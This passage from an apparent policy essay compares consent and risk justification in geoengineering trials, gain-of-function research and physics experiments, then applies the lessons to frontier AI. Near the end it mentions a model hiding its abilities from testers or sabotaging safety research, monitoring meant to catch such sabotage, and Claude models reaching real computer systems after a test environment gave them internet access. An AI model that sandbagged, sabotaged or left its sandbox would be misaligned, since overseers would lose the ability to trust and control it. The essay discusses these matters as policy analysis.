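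Early on 5 June, all five council members voted to end the experiment anyway. They wanted more analysis of the health effects and were unhappy that the researchers had not approached the air and water regulators. They also worried about how close the spraying was to the public, especially to young people.

Alameda's council could refuse because the city owned the pier and had leased it to the museum. If the ship had been at a private dock, the council might have had no say. It was also deciding only whether to allow the spraying near its residents, and had no mandate to decide for people elsewhere whom cloud brightening might help.

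The British volunteers had heard about SPICE from organisers who wanted their opinion, and they were mostly willing to let it proceed. Alameda's councillors learned about an experiment that was already running. This difference in timing may help explain why the two groups answered differently, though they also had different responsibilities, since the councillors had to face residents at the next election and the volunteers did not.

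### ARIA and Stardust

Britain returned to outdoor trials in spring 2025, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, approved funding for several. ARIA announced the projects and said researchers would have to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before working outdoors. If researchers follow these requirements, residents should hear about a trial sooner than the Saami or the people of Alameda did.

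Even after consultation, ARIA makes the decision, apart from any permits a trial might need. Planetary Security Initiative's *Hacking the planet* (2025) criticises the agency for letting its directors allocate funds with minimal peer review and for being exempt from freedom of information law. ARIA can also pay for experiments abroad, where the rules may be looser. Residents would have to rely on what the agency chose to tell them, so they would be poorly placed to object.

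A private company can avoid even this much scrutiny. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million from investors in October 2025 to develop a reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. The company says that only governments should decide whether to use the technology. That is a sensible limit on deployment, but Stardust still decides how far to develop the system first. A government offered a finished product would then have to decide under pressure from investors who needed its approval.

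### Whether research builds momentum

The critics of these trials feared that small experiments would lead to large ones. The philosopher Dale Jamieson warned in 1996 that research often "leads unreflectively to development". Once a project has staff, patents and an institution behind it, some people have an interest in continuing it. In a 2025 letter about ARIA, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann added that somebody else might use what the researchers had learned. If they are right, the researchers' own caution doesn't help much.

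In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O’Loughlin and Visioni reply that the critics overlook the experiments' purpose. Nearly everything scientists know about stratospheric geoengineering comes from computer models, and the models give different results for how tiny particles form, clump together and spread. Releasing a small amount outdoors could resolve some of these differences and help governments make a better-informed decision, which might be to leave the technology alone.

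O'Loughlin and Visioni limit this defence to experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models. They class practical trials, such as finding out how high an aircraft can fly, separately as feasibility tests. SCoPEx fits their definition of an experiment well. SPICE does not, because engineers would have learned from its hose how to deliver particles, but little about what the particles would do. So the people who objected to SPICE's purpose had noticed a real difference. O'Loughlin and Visioni also assume that solar geoengineering is worth researching, which many of their opponents deny.

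In *Governing Prometheus*, Hofbauer (2024) denies that it is always wrong for research to commit a society to a technology. He argues that it depends on which values the research locks in and whether people could reverse them later. This seems right, but it makes starting geoengineering harder to justify, since stopping abruptly could cause rapid warming.

So far, momentum has not kept every geoengineering project going. SPICE and SCoPEx never flew, and the spraying in Alameda lasted about a month. But in each case, somebody outside the research team could withhold money or a site. Stardust's fundraising suggests that work can continue elsewhere after public institutions have hesitated.

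Jamieson's warning applies more strongly to frontier AI. A geoengineering researcher can study a few kilograms of particles without building a system that cools the planet, but an AI developer usually has to train a more capable model before studying it. The finished model can also earn money straight away, which gives the company a reason to keep going.

### When the people refusing caused the problem

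A right to refuse can also protect the people most responsible for the problem. Suppose an island state is losing its land to the sea and wants a cooling programme, but a country that has burned coal for two centuries blocks it. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal if the people refusing are the main contributors to the emissions that made the intervention necessary.

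Emissions are a poor guide to which individuals should lose their say, even if it would be hard to sympathise with a polluter that vetoed the remedy. A child in Texas did not choose the state's power stations and would still have to live with any change in the rain. Overriding one country's refusal also does not mean that anyone else has agreed. The Saami Council's objection would still stand, because reindeer herders have contributed very little to global emissions.

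If the same reasoning applied to AI, frontier developers would lose authority because they are among the main contributors to the danger. They could hardly insist that a slowdown requires their consent. The farmer in Malawi, who had no part in creating the risk, would keep the right to refuse it.

### Telling people early and letting them refuse

In both Kiruna and Alameda, people learned of the plans from somebody other than the researchers. This became a grievance in itself, which evidence that the tests were safe could not remove. Early disclosure would have let the researchers discover the objections before they booked a launch site or set up a sprayer, though it would not have guaranteed agreement.

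Researchers who disclose their plans voluntarily put themselves at a disadvantage, though. Stilgoe and colleagues compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from about the same time. E-PEACE's results were clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not use the word and attracted less attention. If openness brings opposition and a duller label avoids it, the SCoPEx researcher's conclusion is easy to understand. A rule that made everyone disclose would remove the advantage of saying less. Frontier developers have the same incentive to stay quiet, since a company that described its most dangerous training runs in advance would invite protests that its quieter rivals avoided.

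These cases also show that a power to refuse can work without giving everyone on Earth a veto. But that power fell to a funder, a launch-site operator and a landlord, largely because of what they happened to own. None of them represented all the people the technology might eventually affect. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) discusses a framework that would assign the power deliberately, by requiring an independent body to approve risky climate research before it starts. Legal Planet suggests that universities might treat this as a precedent for other high-risk technologies.

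Britain's research councils could stop SPICE because they funded it. A frontier developer raises its own money, and if a local council rejects its data centre, it can train the model in another city. An independent reviewer would therefore need legal authority to stop the developer.

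## What the dispute over gain-of-function research settled and left open

Gain-of-function research here means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The researchers usually hope to prevent pandemics, but a virus that escaped from their laboratory could start one. The danger therefore arises during the research itself, as it does with frontier AI. The American government pays for much of this research, so it can stop that work without a new law.

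### The ferret experiments

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. The natural virus had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it seldom passed between people. The teams wanted to know whether that could change, so that health officials could watch for warning signs. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that both teams worked under subcontracts of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

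A federal advisory board on biosecurity first recommended that journals leave out the methods, in case terrorists copied them. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work from January 2012 to February 2013. The board eventually approved full publication of revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. But it was deciding only whether to publish, and people outside the laboratories had already borne the risk of creating the viruses.

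Critics soon worried about accidents as much as terrorism. Fouchier had called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

### Rules written for volunteers and laboratory staff

Fouchier had broken no rule, and his institution's biosafety reviewers had approved the work. Research ethics grew largely out of abuses against experimental subjects. In 1947, the judges who tried 23 people over Nazi medical experiments listed ten conditions for permissible research, now called the Nuremberg Code. As New England Diary recounts, the first is the subject's voluntary consent, and subjects may also withdraw at any time. The ferret studies had no human subjects, so they required no one's consent. Safety rules treated an accidental infection mainly as a hazard to staff. Neither set of protections covered a bus driver in Rotterdam, who was not a research subject or an employee.

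*The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) proposed to close this gap by applying two of the Code's other conditions to any research that threatens public health. The experiment must be expected to produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide, and its risks must be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had already made a similar argument, reasoning that if researchers owe this much to a few volunteers, they owe at least as much to millions of people who never volunteered.

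One objection is that the Code was meant for experiments on people. Evans and colleagues accept this, but argue that the ethical reasons behind it apply to risky research in general. That seems right, since it would be strange if a researcher needed a better reason to endanger ten volunteers than to endanger a city.

The two conditions still protect the city less than the Code protects volunteers. The Code requires them in addition to consent, so it forbids an experiment on an unwilling prisoner however valuable and proportionate the experiment is. Applied to the public without the consent requirement, the conditions permit an experiment that everyone at risk would refuse.

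Defenders of the ferret studies could also try to show that the work met both conditions. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argued that no other method could have proved that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that this proof did little to protect public health, which was the purpose of the work. Most of the bird flu sequences in a major American database were more than eight months old by the time the public could see them, so officials would probably spot a dangerous strain too late. Even when another bird flu, H7N9, gave much stronger warning signs by infecting people, most of China's live bird markets stayed open. Lipsitch and Galvani preferred safer work, such as computer modelling, studies of single viral proteins, and vaccines against many strains at once.

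Critics of the experiments also pointed out that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Casadevall and Michael Imperiale answered that this would be a reason to doubt the danger as well as the benefit. But it weakens the case for the benefit more, because the experiment can help with vaccines only if the next natural pandemic strain resembles the laboratory one, while the laboratory strain only has to escape and spread to do harm.

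Basic science can also have benefits nobody foresees, so any list of its benefits is incomplete. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow’s Pathogen Research* (2024), an international task force observed that a safer study may have unforeseen benefits too, so the possibility of such benefits is a reason to do science in general rather than the riskier experiment. The task force also held that the promise of knowledge alone cannot justify risking other people's lives.

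### Two estimates, millions of times apart

Whether a risk is proportionate depends on its size, and the two sides were very far apart on how large this one was. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, wanted numbers in place of what they called "unquantified and unverifiable assurances" that laboratories were safe. NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) records that they submitted their paper to the advisory board.

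One estimate of the pandemic risk from laboratories starts with past accidents. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, have had about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. In simple models of influenza, an infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% that a given laboratory causes a pandemic.

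Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Both ends of that range use the higher probability, 0.1%; at 0.01%, the lower end would be 200. The range depends much more on the assumed death toll, which varies 700-fold, than on the chance of an accident, which varies tenfold.

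Fouchier started from the same accident data and concluded that his research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, explains that Fouchier's calculation allowed for precautions his laboratory had taken beyond the ordinary requirements of biosafety level 3, such as vaccinating staff against H5N1.

The government later commissioned its own assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic.

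| Estimate | What it covers | How often an accident would cause a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One level 3 laboratory | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the United States | Once in 1,000 to 50,000 years |
| Fouchier | His own research | Once in 33 billion years |

Fouchier's risk estimate is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, partly because they considered a typical laboratory and he considered one that he knew to be unusually careful. A laboratory with vaccinated staff may well be much safer than average.

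Getting from "much safer" to 33 billion years, though, requires the strong assumption that precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has seven safeguards, each of which stops nine accidents out of ten. If they fail independently, together they cut the risk ten-million-fold. But if all seven fail at once in one accident out of 1,000, perhaps because an exhausted worker skips the whole procedure, the risk falls by slightly less than a thousandfold, and an eighth safeguard of the same kind would make almost no difference. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small chance of a shared failure can make a very reassuring estimate of the risk far too low.

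Past accidents are also evidence against the lowest figure, at least for the field as a whole. Lipsitch and Galvani note that an influenza strain that circulated from 1977 to 2009 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists laboratory outbreaks of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Small yearly risks also add up. Lipsitch and Galvani calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one staff infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculate that the same amount of work would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

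Selgelid warns that even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, others might repeat the work under worse conditions. Frontier developers who describe themselves as the careful ones face the same problem, because a company's estimate of the danger from its own models leaves out what its rivals do with the methods it has demonstrated.

People arguing over pathogen research could at least start from a record of accidents. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a developer and a critic who disagree about the chance of extinction have much less evidence to settle it with. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is right, the risk from AI is ten times the top of Gryphon's range, and the outcome would be far worse than a pandemic.

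### Selgelid's eight principles

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, who doubted that better numbers would settle the dispute. Gryphon had too little data to quantify the benefits, and without a figure for lives saved, it is hard to say whether the research would save more lives than it put at risk. Even with complete figures, people would still have to decide how much scientific knowledge is worth for its own sake. Selgelid therefore proposed eight principles.

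| Principle | Research is more acceptable when |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses a more important question |
| Proportionality | It is likely to answer the question, and its expected benefits exceed its risks |
| Minimisation of risks | No safer study would do as well, and the researchers have taken reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | People could better control the dangers |
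| Justice | The risks do not fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, and anyone harmed receives compensation |
| Good governance | Decisions reflect citizens' values and their attitudes to risk |
| Evidence | Decision-makers know more about the risks, the benefits and what the public values |
| International outlook | Other countries accept the research and have a part in decisions about it |

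None of these principles is a condition that research must meet. Selgelid thinks research can be more or less acceptable, ranging from studies that researchers may have a duty to carry out to studies that nobody should fund. Work with a weakened strain of a virus already spreading on farms might do well on most of the principles, while recreating an extinct virus out of curiosity would do badly on nearly all of them.

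This is a sensible way to compare two proposals, and it avoids drawing a sharp moral distinction between studies that fall just above and just below some line. It is less helpful to an official who must approve or reject a single proposal. Because the principles have no minimum scores, a study's great importance could also make up for its sponsors ignoring the public altogether.

Consent is not among the eight principles. The closest is good governance, which implies that if citizens are more cautious than scientists, officials should turn down some experiments whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. But officials could learn citizens' views from a survey, and answering a survey does not amount to consenting to the risk.

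### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It did so before it had Gryphon's estimate and without requiring critics to prove that the research was too dangerous. Supporters then had to persuade the government to let the research resume. The government allowed some exceptions, including some work to develop an animal model for studying MERS.

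During the pause, which lasted more than three years, the advisory board and the National Academies examined the research, and anyone could send in comments. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) shows how divided the scientists were. Opponents had formed the Cambridge Working Group and supporters had formed Scientists for Science, although one commenter had signed both groups' statements. The microbiologist David Relman had called it unethical to endanger so many people while asking nobody outside science for their views. The pause widened the consultation to include people outside science, but they had no power to refuse.

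On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review of each proposal. Researchers and their institutions had to satisfy expert reviewers and the department that they met all eight conditions, including that the benefits justified the risks and that they could do the work safely. This settled part of the argument in the critics' favour, since researchers had to justify the danger their work posed to outsiders before the experiment began. But the reviewers answered to the department, and nobody sought the agreement of the people at risk.

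The department also required that no equally effective and less risky method could "address the same question". Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that almost any experiment can pass this test, because changing the method usually changes the question slightly. A study of single proteins cannot show whether a whole virus will spread between ferrets, even if it would do more for vaccines. Evans would compare experiments by their intended benefits. Gryphon had found gain-of-function research uniquely useful for only nine of 24 scientific and health goals concerning influenza, and three of 13 concerning coronaviruses.

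Evans argues that funders already influence which questions researchers study, and that society limits that choice when an experiment endangers people. Evans makes these points in response to the possible objection that researchers should be free to choose their own questions. A study can meet the requirement that benefits exceed risks, which others would rely on, and still be a worse choice than a safer study.

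A frontier developer could use the same loophole. If the question is how the next, more capable model will behave, the developer can fully answer it only by building that model, so building it would always count as necessary under the department's wording. If the purpose is to make AI safe or to cure a disease, the developer has to compare the new model with work on existing or specialised ones.

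In 2024, the government combined its rules on dangerous pathogens with those on research that people could misuse. Researchers and universities still had to justify their work to the agency paying for it. The Center for Health Security (2023) had urged officials to extend the rules to laboratories that take no federal money, since an escaped virus is equally dangerous to the public whoever paid for the research.

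Donald Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and told agencies to suspend research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics of the suspensions pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Researchers can no longer win funding for these experiments by justifying them well enough.

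Research that might fall into one of the seven categories can still go ahead after review. The lead researcher must state in writing whether the work falls into one, and the university must certify the application under penalty of law. If it might, they send a full assessment of its risks and benefits, through the funding agency, to a new independent panel. The panel must be satisfied that the experiment will not fall into any of the categories, and then makes a recommendation to the agency.

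This arrangement still depends heavily on researchers' own initial judgement. The Blog of the APA's *The increasing global biosecurity threat* (2025) points out that people whose careers depend on such research have a conflict of interest. Each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered, and researchers who make a false declaration can lose federal funding for five years. Frontier developers' judgements about their own models could use a similar check.

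Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, said the policy might prove too lax or too strict. Both are possible because much depends on how people interpret the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". A confident researcher may decide that it does not apply, and a nervous university may give up harmless work to avoid a penalty. The American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

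The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the panel and 120 days to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the panel and the guidance are in place.

The public has still not been asked for its consent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the ban as fulfilling a pledge to the American people. An elected president ordered the ban, so it has some democratic authority. But when the panel clears an experiment, it will accept a risk on behalf of people in Rotterdam and Malawi as well as Wisconsin. The panel's members must be officials, or specialists in fields ranging from microbiology to ethics, and no places are reserved for ordinary citizens. Universities are encouraged, but not required, to include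 local people on their committees.

NIH has consulted more widely on a separate draft policy for laboratory safety. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), it held six regional listening sessions for researchers and members of the public, and took written comments until 19 October 2026. That is more consultation than Rotterdam's residents had in 2011, but NIH is still not bound by the responses.

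### When the money is private

Each of these policies worked mainly through federal money. In 2014, officials could halt a line of research across the country by declining to pay for it. Frontier developers raise money from investors and customers, so no single funder can pause them. An investor who thinks a model is too dangerous can sell their shares, but someone else will buy them.

The rules on pathogens, too, have a gap for privately funded research. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report such research every year, but the ban does not cover it. The government acknowledges that stopping it would require legislation and has left the matter to a working group.

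The ban also does not cover most purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new pathogens. The ban takes effect when somebody applies for federal money to make such a pathogen. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that another group of officials will monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

Commercial benefits also change the justification. A virologist can gain grants, publications and prestige from a risky experiment, but has no product to sell when it succeeds. Because frontier developers sell what they build, they and their customers have a much stronger reason to resist a pause. Sales also give developers quick evidence that people find the work useful, which the ferret researchers never had.

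A company's revenue has limited value as evidence under the Nuremberg conditions. It shows what customers will pay for help with coding or legal drafting, but those prices do not reflect the danger to anyone else. Revenue also does not show that the benefits are humanitarian, or that a safer system could not provide them.

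## What a justification must contain, and how present disclosures compare

A developer that can't justify the risk by pointing to its sales has to offer a better justification. Philosophers, economists and the developers themselves have asked for different things in a justification, seven in total.

| What the justification contains | Who asks for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A risk estimate, with its uncertainty | Bostrom and Jones; contractualists | The size of a danger affects what could outweigh it |
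| A reason why nothing safer would bring the benefit | Contractualists; Steigleder; the Nuremberg Code | People can reject a risk if a lower one would do about as well |
| An account of who gains and who loses | Hansson; contractualists | A gain on average can hide people who lose |
| Safeguards | The developers; Steigleder | A company can't call itself careful without them |
| Conditions for stopping | Defenders of consent; Bostrom and Jones | A patient may withdraw, and a good gamble can become a bad one |
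| Independent checking | Defenders of public reason | Outsiders must be able to test the evidence |
| Remedies | Endörfer; Steigleder | Victims keep a complaint until somebody makes up their loss |

Some moral views require only part of the list. Someone who cares only about the total benefit can ignore who gains and whether victims receive anything, so a developer could satisfy Bostrom's simple rule without meeting Hansson's standard. A strict defender of consent would treat all seven items only as information people need before they decide. Selgelid's principles for pathogen research overlap with much of the list.

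### How much risk other industries may impose

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE rules out, barring exceptional reasons, any activity that gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, whatever the benefits. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. It regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may have to tolerate a risk for the sake of jobs or electricity, if the operator makes it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

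HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A measure can therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be compulsory. The operator has to show that a measure is grossly disproportionate before rejecting it, a rule that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

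ALARP would be very demanding for frontier AI. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. At $1 million a life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a middle-aged American, that is worth $8 billion, and ALARP could require a developer to spend more than that. But ALARP applies to risks already below the upper limit, and the estimates for AI are above it.

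| Risk | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI, on Evan Hubinger's estimate | About 1 in 100 |
| Limit for a worker's death | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human extinction from AI, if forecasters' 3% this century is spread evenly | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Limit for an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |
| Limit for the death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
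| Broadly acceptable risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the limit for the public, and the forecasters' is about four times. The Delphi panel's probabilities are higher still, though they cover less severe catastrophes. HSE treats its limits as guidelines and says most British industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year.

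The limit for accidents that kill 50 people is meant for places such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, and applying it to extinction takes it far beyond its intended use. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be one in 800 billion a year.

A developer could reply that AI will save more people than it kills. The regulator accepts this argument for electricity, which gives each person about a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by it each year but also powers lifts and life-support machines. It does not normally accept the argument for risks above the upper limit. The British system therefore gives each person something like a right against large risks, and weighs costs against benefits only below that limit. Someone who considers only expected benefits would see no reason for the limit,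 but would then have to defend letting a factory kill one in 100 of its neighbours each year if its products saved enough people elsewhere.

Aviation authorities want failures that prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). These limits usually concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon, rather than the probability of a disaster.

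Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers rarely explain how they combine separate risks. These risks can add up within one model, as they do over many releases.

### Who has to prove what

A numerical limit is of little use when nobody can estimate the probability. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) instead apply the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, when an activity may cause serious and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures. They argue that the principle is part of international law and, together with the right to life, obliges governments to regulate AI's extinction risk. Lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires, and the duty would fall on states rather than companies.

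A well-known problem with precaution is that a rule against everything that might do irreversible harm could forbid both the technology and a ban on it, since the ban could also lead to deaths.

The principle is more useful for deciding who must produce the evidence. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a model would deceive its operators. If critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, the company can release it, but if the company has to prove that it is safe, the release must wait. Häggström places the burden of proof on developers, and there are good reasons to agree. Developers create the danger and hold the models and the test results, and a mistaken release could be much harder to undo than a mistaken delay.

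For a dying patient, the harm from delay is also irreversible. This is a reason not to demand certainty, which no developer could provide anyway, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the public. A fairer demand would follow the British rule by requiring the developer to show that the risk is below a stated limit and that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

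### The atmosphere and the collider

Physicists have had to produce such evidence before. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They gave no probability and acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. Their report called for further work, but it is dated 1946, the year after the first test, so that call may not have reached the project's leaders before the test.

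*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Adrian Kent, 2003) discusses an interview, published in 1959, with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the report that would produce such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. If Compton meant what he said, he was willing to accept an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths, and the public had no part in setting that limit.

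The second case is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In 1999, before it started, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group relied on the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and the other on the rate at which stars explode.

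The group that studied stars concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, and called this bound safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive, which gave an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He argued that the bound was not reassuring by itself, because nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

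The other group's most cautious assumptions gave a bound of about one in 10,000, which it described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew that description, tightened the bound to one in 100,000, and said the theoretical arguments were enough. But the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original paper, and Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval.

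Kent stressed that these figures were the highest risks the evidence could not rule out, and that the true risk might well be zero. He objected to the standard for deciding what risk was acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste do not allow more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Killing all six billion people would mean roughly a billion times as many deaths, so he argued that a consistent limit would be about one in a million billion a year. This is roughly a thousand times stricter than the limit extrapolated from industrial accidents, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on which rule one starts from.

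The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others suggested a collider would be acceptable if it were less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but pointed out that a laboratory would then have to argue the risk was worth taking and could not also call it negligible.

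Kent wanted people to agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. A companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, describes a procedure in which one team makes the case for safety and another looks for flaws.

That second team is important because a safety argument can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that the Brookhaven collider ran for five years on a flawed safety report before two outside researchers noticed the gap and repaired the argument. The theory behind an argument can also change. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Frank Wilczek had assumed colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined that assumption.

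The total risk has two parts:

risk = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose the risk is one in a billion if an argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the estimate from the argument alone, and making that estimate more precise would barely change the total.

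AI developers have weaker grounds for claiming safety than the physicists had. Accepted theory implied that the collider was harmless, and similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable theory showing that superintelligence would be harmless, and no natural examples of it to study.

### What a safety case can show

In several industries, companies set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For example, an AI developer might claim that a model will not sabotage the company's safety research. The evidence could be that the model fails when testers ask it to attempt sabotage, and that monitoring catches employees who imitate a sabotaging model. A critic can then challenge each piece of evidence separately, perhaps by arguing that the model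 hid its ability from testers or that it would sabotage the work in ways no employee thought of.

A few developers already use safety cases for particular dangers, and some researchers want safety cases to show that the total chance of catastrophe stays below a limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers designed the method for mature technologies. The method cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a well-written safety case may give people false confidence.

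A safety case also depends on its weakest evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in dangerous ways. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. The employees may be right about a model they use every day, but an aviation regulator would be unlikely to accept a survey of pilots as proof that an aircraft was safe.

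### One company's framework and system card

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers create much of the danger anyway, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report.

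The outline of Anthropic's framework is close to a justification, and safeguards are its strongest part. The framework matches each dangerous ability with planned protections, such as filters that block requests about weapons and closer monitoring inside the company. Anthropic also admits in it that the company cannot by itself guarantee the safety of very advanced AI.

The risk estimate is weaker. Anthropic (2026) has described Risk Reports as quantifying risk. But in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document it published about the new models' abilities and dangers, Anthropic graded the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in words, as "low rather than very low". It raised the grade because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside contractor's test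 environment gave them internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable grade, but "low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and British regulators would treat those two risks very differently. The grade also covers existing models, whereas Hubinger's 10% figure mostly concerns systems that nobody has built. The framework does not require Anthropic to estimate the risk of its whole plan, so Anthropic can leave the largest danger out of every report.

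The framework requires Anthropic to discuss the benefits "to the world", but not to say who receives them or whether a safer system could provide them. It also contains nothing about compensation. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misaligned behaviour, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A call-centre worker who fears losing a job would not find that risk covered there.

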